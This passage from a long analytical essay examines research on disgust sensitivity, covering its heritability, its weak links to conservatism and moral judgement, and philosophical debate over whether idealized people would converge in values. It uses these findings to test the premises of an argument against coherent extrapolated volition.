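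The 34% estimate of heritability is probably the best single one for ordinary questionnaire scores, because it comes from a large sample. Heritability is likely to be higher for lasting differences. If about a quarter of the variance in a single score is noise or passing mood, as the Japanese retest suggests, genes account for .34 out of .75, or about 45%, of the rest. This calculation is rough because the studies used different samples.

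Nobody knows which genes are responsible. *Preliminary examination of disgust learning as a potential OCD endophenotype* mentions earlier work that linked two genes to disgust proneness, but early reports about single genes and personality have often failed to replicate. The study itself found that relatives of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were not significantly more prone to disgust than other people. This is not strong evidence against heritability. Parents, siblings and children share about half their genes with the patients, so with a heritability of 34%, they would be expected to show only about a sixth of the patients' extra disgust, which a small study could easily miss.

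### Why people vary

Tybur and colleagues review three explanations of why some people are more easily disgusted than others: that disgust sensitivity is part of a general tendency to become upset, that children copy it from their parents, and that it adjusts to the local danger of disease. They conclude that the evidence supports none of the three.

*General emotionality.* Most disgust questionnaires correlate only weakly with neuroticism, and neuroticism is unrelated to how disgusting people find food that someone has spat on. There may still be some connection, since Schwambergová and colleagues found correlations of .24 and .23 between general anxiety and the pathogen items of the Three Domain scale, though these amount to only about 6% shared variance.

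Copying parents doesn't seem to explain much of the variation in disgust sensitivity. If it did, fraternal twins would be nearly as alike as identical twins, and the shared environment would account for much of the variance. The twin studies put its share at about zero. Parents and children do have similar scores, and children don't seem to feel disgust until they are about five (three in some studies), by which time they have seen their parents recoil from many things. But according to the review, a trait can appear late without anyone teaching it, as teeth and beards do, and parents pass on genes as well as habits.

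More recent evidence does little to support this explanation. Kaňková and colleagues found that mothers with higher disgust scores had more easily disgusted three-year-olds, and suggested that the mothers shape their children's disgust. But the mothers rated both themselves and their children, and the study couldn't separate upbringing from genes. Parents might still influence young children in ways that fade by adulthood. They could also teach a child which things are disgusting without affecting how strongly the child reacts to them.

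*Local disease.* *Disgust and Contamination* (Skolnick and Dzokoto, 2013) compared 103 students in Ghana, where infectious disease has historically been common, with 96 in the United States, and found that the Ghanaian students scored higher on disgust. But two countries can differ in many other ways, and a later study of 30 nations found no link between disease rates and disgust. A study of 284 adults in Bangladesh used monthly health records from their early childhood and found that those who had had diarrhoea and pneumonia more often were no more easily disgusted as adults.

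It isn't clear that people should be more easily disgusted where disease is common. Tybur and colleagues imagine a sensitive person with a 1% chance of touching each source of infection they notice, and a less sensitive person with a 5% chance. If each meets one source a day, their chances of at least one contact in a week are 7% and 30%, so being sensitive helps a lot. If each meets 50 a day, the chances are 97% and almost 100%. The sensitive person still misses out on food and company but gains hardly any protection.

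Boggs and colleagues see their pandemic results as support for the local-disease theory, and the small rise among the people they retested does give it some support. But a change of about a tenth of a standard deviation explains little of how much people differ in ordinary times.

Other possible causes include hunger, dependence on other people and sexual strategy, but so far these are mostly proposals for research. Some of the variation may just result from random genetic mutations. If that is why Nora feels disgust and Tom doesn't, the difference would not mean that she faces more danger than he does.

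### Why heritable does not mean unchangeable

Heritability describes differences within a population, so a figure of 34% doesn't mean that a third of Nora's disgust comes from her genes. It also doesn't mean that a third of the differences are fixed. Height is highly heritable, yet in many countries people are much taller than their great-grandparents because they ate better as children. *A Brief Review of Genetic Approaches to the Study of Food Preferences* gives heritabilities of .37 to .54 for liking vegetables among children aged three to five, and plenty of children who refuse vegetables grow up to enjoy them. Disgust could likewise be heritable and still weaken with repeated exposure.

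Genes can also influence disgust through experience. Suppose identical twins with a slight inborn aversion to mess avoid mud, animals and other people's cups, and so never get used to them. A twin study would count all of their resulting disgust as genetic, although more exposure to these things might have prevented much of it.

Heritability estimates can't support premise 3 of the argument, the claim that differences in values would survive idealization. Twin studies compare people living in ordinary conditions, none of whom knew every relevant fact or had the character they wished to have. A heritability estimate from one set of conditions doesn't carry over to another, and the conditions that CEV describes are unlike any that researchers have observed.

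High heritability can even accompany small differences. Suppose disgust scores have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100, of which 34 is due to genetic differences and 66 to unshared experience. If idealization cancelled every effect of experience and left the genetic effects alone, heritability would rise from 34% to 100%, but the variance would fall to 34 and the standard deviation to about 5.8, so people would be much more alike. If idealization instead cancelled the genetic effects and left those of experience, heritability would fall to zero, but the standard deviation would still be about 8.1. Neither outcome is a prediction, but a heritability of 34% is compatible with both. These calculations also concern feelings of disgust, whereas premise 3 is about values.

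### Whether premise 1 is true

Premise 1 is well supported if "durably" means over several years of adult life. In most of the studies, people who were more easily disgusted than others at the start tended to remain so, and even a pandemic made little difference. The longest of these studies lasted less than four years, though, and its 163 participants were all mothers, most of them with university degrees. No study seems to have followed the same people's disgust for decades.

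Twin studies help fill this gap. A bad mood on the day of the questionnaire wouldn't make a woman's answers resemble her twin's. If adult identical twins resemble each other in disgust sensitivity, and growing up in the same home doesn't explain it, the cause is probably something they have had since conception. This suggests that at least a third of the variation has lasting causes, though genes can have different effects at different ages.

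The evidence doesn't show that the more easily disgusted of two particular people will remain so for life, and two people who score as far apart as Nora and Tom will usually score closer together on a second test. But the argument depends only on many people differing in a lasting way, and they very probably do. A critic would do better to question whether such differences affect what people value.

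## Disgust sensitivity, political conservatism and moral judgement

Premise 2 of the argument is that differences in disgust sensitivity shape what people value as well as what they feel. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare disgust scores with political views, many of them about what other people should be allowed to do. Easily disgusted people tend to be slightly more conservative, but it is much harder to tell whether their disgust is part of the reason.

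### The link with conservatism

Inbar, Pizarro and Bloom (2008) conducted the first study of the subject, *Conservatives are more easily disgusted than liberals*. They gave eight questions from the Disgust Scale to 181 American adults, who also rated themselves from very liberal to very conservative. With sex held constant, disgust predicted conservatism with a coefficient of .22, which can be read much like a correlation. Controlling for religious affiliation as well made almost no difference. Republicans scored only slightly higher than Democrats on the four-point disgust scale (2.66 versus 2.56), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

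The researchers then recruited 91 students, 84 of whom finished a longer survey with all 32 disgust items and ten political issues. The coefficient for conservatism was .27. It was .36 for opposing abortion and .35 for opposing same-sex marriage. The researchers had predicted a strong link on these two issues because both concern sexual purity. But the largest coefficient, .39, was for thinking that tax cuts had helped the economy, which the researchers hadn't predicted and didn't find again in later studies. With only 84 people, any of these figures could be wrong by about .2, so the result for tax cuts is a reason to be cautious about the results for abortion and same-sex marriage.

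To check whether the scale's items on sex were responsible, the researchers repeated the analysis with only eight items about things like maggots and the smell of urine. The coefficient for same-sex marriage fell to .24, but the one for abortion was still .39, so the items on sex don't explain the whole link.

Inbar's group later found the link between disgust sensitivity and conservatism in two large samples, one of which included people from 121 countries. The link remained when they controlled for five broad personality traits, including openness to experience. People who are less open to new experiences tend to be both more easily disgusted and more conservative, so openness could have explained the whole link. Conservatism was most strongly related to contamination disgust, which concerns diseases that people catch from each other.

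Terrizzi, Shook and McDaniel's 2013 meta-analysis of 24 studies found a "moderate, positive relationship" between social conservatism and the strength of the behavioural immune system (quoted in *Disgust and the Politics of Sex*). However, 23 of the studies used American or Canadian samples, and the meta-analysis counted several different things, including religiosity and collectivism, as social conservatism.

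In *Parasite Stress and Pathogen Avoidance Relate to Distinct Dimensions of Political Ideology*, Tybur, Inbar and colleagues (2016) gave the pathogen items of the Three Domain scale to 11,501 people in 30 countries. They also measured traditionalism, which is agreement with statements like "old-fashioned values are still the best guide to living". The average correlation between the two was only .10, or .14 after correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires. It was .11 in the United States, .33 in Finland, −.01 in Spain and −.09 in Poland. Sweden had the highest correlation, .37, but its sample was just 117 people.

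The link is therefore real in most places where researchers have looked, but it is probably smaller than the early American studies suggested.

### How much a correlation of .20 tells us

If disgust sensitivity and conservatism correlate at .20, they share 4% of their variance (.20² = .04).

If disgust sensitivity and conservatism are both normally distributed, with a correlation of .20, someone who is above the median in disgust sensitivity has about a 56% chance of being above the median in conservatism too.

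We can picture everyone as a point on a flat map, scattered evenly in all directions around the centre. Each trait corresponds to a direction on the map, and the people above the median in that trait fill the half of the map on that side. If two traits are unrelated, their directions are at right angles and the two halves overlap in a 90° wedge. This is half of the 180° that each covers, so someone above the median in one trait has a 50% chance of being above the median in the other. A correlation of .20 reduces the angle between the directions to about 78.5°, the angle whose cosine is .20. The overlap grows to 180 − 78.5 = 101.5°, so the chance rises to 101.5 ÷ 180 = .564, or about 56%.

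Among 1,000 people, 500 would be above the median in disgust sensitivity, and about 282 of those (56%) would also be above the median in conservatism. With the 30-nation correlation of .10, that share falls to 53%.

Nora's and Tom's scores on the pathogen items differ by about 2.5 standard deviations, much more than those of two people on either side of the median. With a correlation of .20, we should expect Nora to be about half a standard deviation more conservative than Tom. But people with the same disgust score vary so much in their politics that the person with Nora's score would be the more conservative in only about 64% of such pairs.

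### Moral judgement and religion

Easily disgusted people also tend to judge wrongdoing more harshly. Donner and colleagues combined data from 72,443 people in a 2023 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of .23 between disgust sensitivity and the severity of moral judgement. In another meta-analysis, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of about .25 between disgust sensitivity and religiosity.

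These results could merely reflect the link between disgust and conservatism, if conservatives are more religious and judge more harshly. *Disgust sensitivity relates to moral foundations independent of political ideology* tested this with data from about 2,478 people, measuring five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Disgust scores still predicted moral concerns when the researchers held political ideology constant. Moral disgust predicted all five, which is unsurprising because its items are about wrongdoing. Sexual disgust predicted all except fairness, with the largest effect for purity. Pathogen disgust, which has the least moral content, had small effects.

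Another worry is that disgust may have no special connection with morality. In *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza asked 202 Americans to judge 21 things that a high-school student might do. Eight hurt someone (such as pushing them to the ground), eight broke a rule (such as wearing a T-shirt to a school that requires uniforms), and five were merely unwise (such as eating junk food). Participants then read the pathogen items of the Three Domain scale and rated how disgusted each would make them, as well as how angry, irritated, anxious, alert and so on.

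Disgust correlated .30 with how wrong people thought it was to hurt someone, and about as strongly (.31) with how wrong they thought the unwise acts were. People who are unusually disgusted by mould on leftovers also tend to judge eating junk food unusually harshly, though few people would call it a moral offence. Other reactions to the same pathogen items, such as feeling alert (.21) or irritated (.18), also predicted harsher judgements of hurting people. In later studies, people with higher disgust scores rated students who acted foolishly as less competent and made more extreme aesthetic judgements. Landy and Piazza conclude that people who have stronger feelings make more extreme judgements, regardless of the kind of feeling or the subject being judged.

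Their own figures don't quite fit such a broad conclusion. Anger at the pathogen items correlated only .05 with judgements of hurting people, and anxiety only .07, so disgust may be somewhat more closely connected to those judgements than most feelings are. The ratings of different feelings also overlapped so much, with correlations of up to .95, that the study couldn't separate their effects.

If Landy and Piazza are right, the finding about moral severity supports premise 2 less than it seems to. Nora may think lying, littering and eating junk food are all worse than Tom does, yet rank them in the same order. They would then differ in how strongly they hold their values rather than in which values they hold. That difference could still matter in a borderline case like the meat, where slightly more severity might turn "I wouldn't eat that" into "nobody should".

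### Whether the questions create the link

Elad-Strenger, Proch and Kessler argue in *Is Disgust a "Conservative" Emotion?* (2020) that conservatives seem more easily disgusted because of which elicitors, or disgusting things, researchers have chosen to ask about. Across five studies, the link between disgust and politics changed when they changed the elicitors. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, one set of scenarios disgusted liberals more and another disgusted conservatives more, especially scenarios about homosexuality. Neither group was more disgusted overall. Among 190 German students, conservatism had a small positive correlation with disgust at bodily things, which came from the scenarios about bad personal hygiene. When the researchers used a scale that names no elicitors, they found no link with politics.

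This is a good objection to the claim that conservatives are more easily disgusted in general, but a weaker one to premise 2. Some things disgust people only because of their values. In *Moderated Mediation of Disgust in the Relationship Between Political Ideology and Food*, for example, a cupcake that looked like a member of the Ku Klux Klan disgusted people whose politics it offended and made them expect it to taste worse. A list with enough such items could make either side look squeamish. But maggots and urine have no obvious political meaning, and disgust at them still predicted conservatism in the study by Inbar and colleagues.

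The lack of a link between conservatism and disgust on the scale without elicitors is harder to explain away. It may mean that conservatives are more disgusted by a few kinds of thing, such as other people's dirt, but not by things in general. Or people who say they are "often" disgusted may be comparing themselves with the people around them, in which case the scale could miss a real difference between groups.

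Another problem, raised by Ruisch and colleagues, is that people may describe themselves inaccurately. In three of their American samples, scores on all or part of the revised Disgust Scale correlated .17 or .18 with conservatism. In one of these samples, of 152 people, they also showed pictures of four things that the scale describes in words: maggots on meat, someone removing a glass eye, a human hand in a jar, and ketchup on vanilla ice cream. Conservatives predicted more disgust at such things than liberals did, but they didn't report more when they saw the pictures. Ratings of the pictures correlated −.10 with conservatism, which is not significantly different from zero.

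Four pictures is a small set, and none shows the kind of contamination between people that is most strongly linked to conservatism. But the choice of pictures can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also compared the pictures with written questions about the same four things and still found a significant difference. Liberals may like to think of themselves as unshockable, or conservatives as fastidious. If so, part of the usual correlation is between people's politics and their self-image. Repeating the test with more people and with pictures of shared cups and sneezing strangers would help.

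Studies of bodily reactions have also had disappointing results. Smith, Oxley and colleagues (2011), in *Disgust Sensitivity and the Neurophysiology of Left-Right Political Orientations*, reported that people with stronger involuntary reactions to disgusting images, such as a man eating a mouthful of worms, leaned further to the right. But as Ruisch and colleagues recount, Bakker and colleagues found no such difference in several large studies. Osmundsen and colleagues failed twice to replicate the finding, and found little evidence for it when they reanalysed all the published results. These failures remove what looked like proof that the link between disgust and conservatism is rooted in biology. They are weaker evidence against a link with felt disgust, because felt disgust doesn't reliably go with strong bodily reactions.

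### What the pandemic did to the link

Conservatives in the United States were less careful about COVID-19 than liberals. This is the opposite of what we would expect if conservatives are more easily disgusted and disgust helps people avoid disease. Ruisch and colleagues found that concern and caution about COVID-19 correlated at about .2 with disgust sensitivity and about −.33 with conservatism.

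These findings are mathematically consistent. If disgust sensitivity correlates .17 with conservatism and .20 with caution, the correlation between conservatism and caution can be anywhere from −.93 to almost 1, because two weak correlations barely limit the third. The remaining puzzle is why a trait that is supposed to shape people's politics had so little influence on their response to a real epidemic.

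This is partly because people followed their party. Republican politicians, above all President Trump, played down the danger. Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2021), in *Of pathogens and party lines*, found that socially conservative Democrats took more precautions than other Democrats, but found no such difference among Republicans. Which party warns of the danger also seems to matter. In large national samples, Relihan, Holman and colleagues (2021), in *The Politics of Pathogens and Pandemics*, found that conservatives reacted more strongly to Ebola in 2014 and liberals more strongly to COVID-19 in 2020, while politics made no difference to how people responded to seasonal flu.

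The link between disgust and politics may even have reversed. In a conference poster, *Pathogen Avoidance and Political Orientation*, Unnvik and Makhanova (2026) combined 71 studies and found that pathogen avoidance was associated with conservatism before the pandemic and with liberalism after it. In a further sample of 1,829 people, those more concerned about avoiding pathogens were more likely to have voted for liberal candidates in 2020 and 2022. The change can't have been immediate on every questionnaire, because Ruisch and colleagues still found a correlation of .18 with conservatism in May and June 2020.

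Such a reversal has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for premise 2. People may have adjusted their answers because, after 2020, saying that they disliked being near people who sneeze became a way to show which political side they were on. In that case politics influences the disgust scores, and the older correlation with conservatism may have arisen in a similar way. Alternatively, people who worry about germs may have moved towards whichever party promised to do something about them. In that case the worry shapes their politics, and which party benefits depends on the parties' positions at the time. Unnvik and Makhanova are testing the first explanation by playing people recordings of coughs and sneezes, to measure disgust without a questionnaire that reveals what is being studied.

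### Why disgust and conservatism might go together

If the link isn't only a product of the questions, its explanation matters here. The possible explanations differ on which values disgust would affect, and only some would apply to Nora's objection to the meat.

*Testing the effects of pathogen threat and sexual strategies on political ideology* (Shook and Oosterhoff, 2020) describes a theory that the link between disgust sensitivity and conservatism comes from people's aims in finding partners. People who want a lasting relationship can benefit from rules against casual sex, since casual sex among other people could tempt their partner away. They may also find casual sex disgusting. On this theory, both the disgust and the conservative views follow from wanting a lasting relationship, and disgust at things like mould explains little of the link.

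The results on abortion and same-sex marriage fit this explanation, as does *Sex, Drugs, and Genes*, a study of 8,118 Finnish twins and their siblings. It found that people who were less open to sex outside a committed relationship condemned recreational drugs more, perhaps because they associate drugs with casual sex. Genes accounted for 53% of the variation in condemnation of drugs and 41% of the variation in sexual disgust. About three quarters of the connection between this openness and condemnation of drugs was genetic.

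People may have less resistance to germs from elsewhere than to local ones. If so, those who worry most about infection might want to keep strangers at a distance, and might therefore favour parties that oppose immigration. This theory predicts that disgust sensitivity is linked to *social dominance orientation*, a preference for some groups to rank above others, which is closely related to prejudice against foreigners and ethnic minorities. The 30-nation study tested it against a rival theory, that disgust makes people attached to the traditions of their own group, since many traditional rules about food, washing and sex help to prevent infection. The rival theory predicts a link between disgust sensitivity and traditionalism.

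Disgust sensitivity had a correlation of .10 with traditionalism and only .04 with social dominance, which fits the second theory better, though both correlations are small. The study also found that countries with more infectious disease were much more traditional, with a correlation of .70. But people in those countries weren't more easily disgusted, so disgust can't explain the link between disease and traditionalism at the level of countries.

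Other researchers still think that attitudes to outsiders help explain the link between disgust and conservatism. Federico, Appleby, Williams and their co-authors found that people who avoid germs from other people tend to be more conservative, and that during the pandemic this applied mainly to germs from foreigners. But someone who particularly dislikes foreigners' germs may simply dislike foreigners, in which case the question already measures the political attitude it is meant to explain. *A meta-analysis of perceived infectability, germ aversion, disgust and outgroup perceptions* (Howard, Davis and Serviss, 2026) combined 74 sources and found that germ aversion was related to how people see other groups, but that believing oneself prone to illness was not. If prejudice were a defence against infection, the people who feel most vulnerable should be the most prejudiced. The Dutch survey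 that followed people through the pandemic also didn't find that fear of disease made them more xenophobic.

Other explanations appeal to broader preferences. *An Old Broom* (2025) links disgust sensitivity to a preference for the known and familiar, and the link mostly held after controlling for political orientation. *New research indicates political conservatism, disgust sensitivity and orderliness are psychologically interrelated* (Dolan, 2019) reports on a study that found a similar link with a preference for order. These preferences could draw people to conservatism even if they never think about infection.

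If sexual strategy explains the link, disgust sensitivity tells us little about what Nora would think of new kinds of food. An explanation based on attachment to tradition or to the familiar would fit her better, since meat grown from human cells breaks one of the oldest food taboos and is very unfamiliar. Even then, people may avoid something themselves without wanting others to avoid it. According to the 30-nation study, its results could reflect a wish to stay away from germs, a wish to control what other people do, or both, and it leaves the question for later research. The argument against CEV requires the results to reflect, at least partly, a wish to control what other people do.

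### Whether disgust changes people's judgements

Surveys can't show that disgust causes anyone's values. Inbar and colleagues think it unlikely that politics shapes how easily people feel disgust in general, because children feel disgust long before they have political opinions. That argument is reasonable for the emotion but weaker for questionnaire answers, which politics may have influenced since the pandemic.

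A more direct test is to disgust some people, for instance with a bad smell, and then ask them to judge something unrelated. *Disgust and the Politics of Sex* reports that a disgusting odour made people's views on sex more conservative and reduced their support for same-sex marriage. If a smell can have this effect, feeling stronger disgust throughout life might have a much larger one.

In 2015, Landy and Goodwin combined 50 of these experiments in a meta-analysis and found that disgust made moral judgements only 0.11 standard deviations harsher on average. Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared.

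A newer meta-analysis seems to contradict them. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, report that disgust intensifies moral judgement by 0.40 standard deviations across 101 studies. But 49 of those studies are correlational. Nobody in them was made to feel disgust; the researchers compared people's scores and converted the correlations to the same units. A correlation of .23, the average that Donner and colleagues found, converts to about 0.47. If the 49 studies averaged that much, the remaining 52 would have to average about 0.33 to bring the overall figure to 0.40. (This is rough, because it gives every study the same weight.)

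The correlational studies probably account for some of the disagreement, but not most of it. The rest may come from which experiments each team included. Landy and Goodwin looked for unpublished experiments, whereas Salvo and colleagues used only peer-reviewed articles, which are more likely to report an effect. Salvo and colleagues also counted a wider range of outcomes as moral, including political orientation, religiosity and guilt. Landy and Goodwin's conclusion that a passing feeling of disgust makes people judge unrelated acts little or no more harshly seems more trustworthy.

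Salvo and colleagues found that lasting disgust sensitivity was more strongly related to moral attitudes than temporarily induced disgust was. We would expect this if premise 2 were true, but also if disgust had no effect and some other trait produced both the sensitivity and the attitudes.

The experiments don't refute premise 2 either. They test whether disgust at one thing affects people's judgement of another, whereas Nora is disgusted by the meat itself and has felt that disgust every time she has thought about the subject. Someone could be unmoved by a bad smell in a laboratory and still have come to believe, after years of recoiling from a practice, that there must be something wrong with it. Researchers can't test that long-term effect in a randomized experiment, because they can't assign people to twenty years of disgust at a practice.

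There is better evidence for influence in the other direction, from moral judgement to disgust. Salvo and colleagues combined 78 studies, with 10,617 participants, and found that wrongdoing increases disgust by about 0.55 standard deviations, although some participants may have said "disgusted" when they meant "angry". Nora could therefore have decided that growing the meat was wrong, perhaps because it seemed disrespectful to human bodies, and felt disgusted only afterwards. Her high scores for mould and sweaty palms would then have played no part in her judgement.

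Twin studies could provide limited evidence on whether disgust sensitivity influences ideology. If it does, some of the genes that affect disgust should also affect ideology. But no twin study seems to have measured both. *Sex, Drugs, and Genes* comes closest, and its main result connects moral views with sexual strategy rather than with disgust at sources of infection. Even a clear genetic overlap wouldn't prove that disgust influences ideology, since the same genes could affect each separately.

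### Whether premise 2 is true

The evidence supports a weaker claim than premise 2. In most of the countries studied, people who said they were more easily disgusted also had a slight tendency to hold more traditional values and to judge others more harshly. We don't know whether their disgust is even a partial cause of those values. Premise 2 is probably true of some people and some practices, since it would be surprising if such an unpleasant feeling never influenced anyone's view of the practices that provoked it. But nobody has shown that premise 2 is true of political outlook in general.

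The effect would also be small. Suppose the correlation between disgust sensitivity and conservatism is .20 and all of it is due to disgust. If everyone became equally sensitive to disgust, the variance in conservatism would fall by 4% and its standard deviation by only 2%, so people would disagree about politics almost as much as they do now. The standard deviation of views on abortion would fall by about 7%, even taking the coefficient of .36 from the 84 students at face value. If deep disagreement is a problem for CEV, most of it must have causes other than disgust.

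Defenders of the argument can reply that it needs only some practices that disgust many people but not others, and that the disgusted people want banned. Disgust would not have to explain whole ideologies. Meat grown from human cells might be one such practice, but in the closest case researchers have studied, genetically modified food, fear seems to matter more than disgust. Defenders could then broaden the argument to include fear and other lasting differences in how people feel. That would make premise 2 easier to believe but premise 3 harder to establish, because each of those feelings would have to keep its influence on people who knew all the facts and had thought them through.

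## Whether people who are fully informed and rational would agree

Premise 3 of the argument is that differences in values between people like Nora and people like Tom would survive idealization. Philosophers have long debated the broader question of whether people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes would want the same things. Those who expect agreement can argue that there are things any rational being would want, or that people are by nature so alike that better thinking would bring them together. Those who expect disagreement must point to a difference between people that neither facts nor reasoning would remove, and temperament is an obvious candidate.

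### Whether reason alone would produce agreement

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, the philosopher Michael Smith argued that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, lists Smith's conditions for full rationality: having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly and, above all, fitting one's desires into a coherent whole.

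Two people could apparently meet all these conditions and still want different things. Smith thought that reasons would then depend on whatever each person happened to desire, and morality would vary from person to person. He therefore required that fully rational people all converge on the same desires, and argued that they probably would. His main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once looked hopeless.

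Sobel replies that much of this agreement came about because people appealed to religious authority, reasoned badly, already shared an upbringing, or addressed their arguments to people in no position to object. History would support Smith only if it contained cases where very different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. The same doubt applies to disgust. If most people stopped objecting to a practice that once revolted them, they might have heard a good argument or just got used to it.

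Hubin (1999) points out in *Converging on values* that learning facts can change even what people want for its own sake. Someone who loves dangerous sports may stop wanting to do them after learning how much this frightens their family. Nora might likewise stop wanting the meat banned if she learned how unhappy a ban would make Tom. But the fact would change her mind only because she already cared about Tom's happiness, and it would not change the mind of someone who didn't.

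Making people's desires coherent may not do much more to bring them into agreement. In an example of Hubin's, someone wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Their desires would be tidier if they wanted all three berries and neither citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake they are making now. Nora may similarly be revolted by meat grown from human cells and untroubled by a blood transfusion. If she looked for a principle to explain this, she could find several, and not all of them would count against the meat.

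Smith now accepts that his original argument was "a failure". In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the best overall consequences, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people can justify to one another. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would need to know which premises are right. But Smith was trying to establish what is right from what ideal reasoners would agree on, so his argument is circular.

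Nora might start from the premise that strong, lasting disgust is evidence of wrongdoing, and Tom from the premise that it isn't. If each could answer every objection the other raised, neither could show that the other had reasoned badly without assuming their own premise.

### Smith's narrower claim

Smith has since defended a more limited kind of convergence. He thinks an agent, meaning anything that acts on its desires and beliefs, can be better or worse at being an agent, just as a parasite can be better or worse at living off its host. The best agents would reliably do what they have reason to do. They could do this more reliably if everyone wanted all agents to be able to gain knowledge and fulfil their desires, and wanted not to interfere with each other. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would have these two desires, whatever else they wanted.

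If Smith is right, an idealized Nora would have a reason to leave Tom alone that she may not recognize now. This wouldn't settle the dispute, because Smith's ideal agents still have to weigh these two desires against their other desires. What counts as interference is also unclear. Smith doesn't protect desires that people can fulfil only by interfering with someone else's. That seems to exclude Nora's wish for a ban, but she could reply that Tom frustrates her desire every time he eats the meat.

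Hubin warned that it is easy to prove convergence by building the right desires into the definition of a rational agent. Smith tries to avoid this by deriving those desires from what an agent is, but he postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. Until he does, someone who feels no need to help others can deny that this makes them a worse agent.

Smith's old and new claims are about every possible rational being. Hubin notes that humans might converge even if rational beings in general would not, because humans begin with similar desires or are inclined to seek agreement. He is pessimistic about human convergence too, but CEV requires agreement only among humans, so it could still be coherent even if Smith's argument fails.

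### Tastes and ideals

People can want different things without disagreeing. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the wine bar. He and a wine drinker can therefore agree on what anyone with a given preference should drink.

Sobel uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to explain how much convergence would require. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation in which he likes it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal because he wants himself not to be cruel even in a situation in which he would want to be. Sobel argues that for complete convergence, rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share the same ideals. People would even have to give up some ideals with no moral content. For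 example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, though they don't think that others are wrong to dress badly.

We can apply Gibbard's test to Nora by asking what she now wants to happen if she ever loses her disgust. If she is happy for everyone to eat the meat in that case, her objection is a taste, and she and Tom may have no deep disagreement. If she wants the meat banned even then, her objection is an ideal. Premise 3 is much more plausible if many easily disgusted people have objections of this second kind. None of the disgust questionnaires measures what people want to happen if their disgust goes away, only how disgusting they find things.

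### The psychological unity of humankind

The appeal to human nature has some support from evolutionary biology. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that all humans share the same complex mental machinery. If gene B is useful only to people who also have gene A, natural selection will hardly favour B until A is common. A mechanism that depends on many genes must therefore evolve one gene at a time, and each gene must spread through almost the whole species before the next becomes useful.

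Yudkowsky argues that complex mechanisms must be nearly universal, apart from some differences between the sexes and rare mutations that break a mechanism. If a mechanism needed six genes, each carried independently by 10% of the population, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six, so the genes would almost never do anyone any good. People vary in smaller ways, as one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another though both have wings. His examples of universal emotions include disgust, which people in every known culture seem to feel and to show with the same facial expression.

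The argument may exaggerate how common A must be. One reader commented that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, as long as B doesn't harm the rest. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) also reports Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's objection that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. But they agree that there has probably been too little time for new complex adaptations to evolve since humans left their ancestral environment. Nora and Tom therefore still probably have the same basic mechanism for disgust.

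They may still reach different verdicts. Suppose, as a simplified version of premise 2, that each person's disgust equals their sensitivity multiplied by the strength of whatever sets it off, and that each person wants a practice banned if their disgust at it exceeds 10. Nora's sensitivity is 3 and Tom's is 1.

| Practice | Strength | Nora's disgust | Tom's disgust | Who wants a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
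| Selling ordinary sausages | 1 | 3 | 1 | Neither |
| Growing meat from human cells | 6 | 18 | 6 | Nora only |
| Selling rotten meat | 20 | 60 | 20 | Both |

Nora and Tom follow the same rule, but they disagree about every practice with a strength between 3.3 and 10. If idealization reduced Nora's sensitivity to 2, they would still disagree about practices with a strength between 5 and 10, including the meat. They would agree about everything if their sensitivities became equal, or if both stopped treating disgust as a reason to ban things.

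The unity of humankind therefore explains why people agree that many things are disgusting, but it doesn't imply that they would agree about the rest. Yudkowsky doesn't claim in his post that it does. When a reader guessed that he was preparing an argument for a shared human morality, an unsigned reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, said he wasn't.

### Hume on blameless differences

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held a similar view of human nature and still expected some disagreement to remain. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he writes that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, and that people disagree about art mostly because their judgement is faulty. They miss details, lack practice, have seen too little to compare, are prejudiced, or lack good sense. The few people with none of these faults are the true judges. Hume takes their joint verdict as the standard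 of taste, which is an early form of idealization.

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show how one judge can be better than another. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume calls this ability to notice small things *delicacy*.

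But Hume thinks even good judges may disagree because of the customs of their country or their temperaments ("the different humours of particular men"). A reader might prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. One critic is very sensitive to faults, while another forgives twenty of them for a single fine passage. Where such a difference is "blameless on both sides", Hume thinks we won't find a standard to settle it.

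Tybur and colleagues found that easily disgusted people react more strongly to a smell associated with pathogens but are no better at detecting it. If disgust sensitivity were a form of what Hume called delicacy, Nora would be a better judge than Tom, because she would notice something about the meat that he missed. The finding suggests it is closer to what Hume called a humour, so neither Nora nor Tom is at fault for how easily they are disgusted.

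This gives premise 3 less support than it may seem to. Hume thinks it is natural for a critic to prefer one style of writing but a mistake to condemn all the others, and Nora wants to ban the meat, not just avoid it. Hume is also much less tolerant of moral differences. He excuses ancient poets for describing princesses who carry water from the spring, but he can't enjoy poems that present cruelty without disapproval. He thinks people who are confident of their moral standard are right not to set it aside for any writer.

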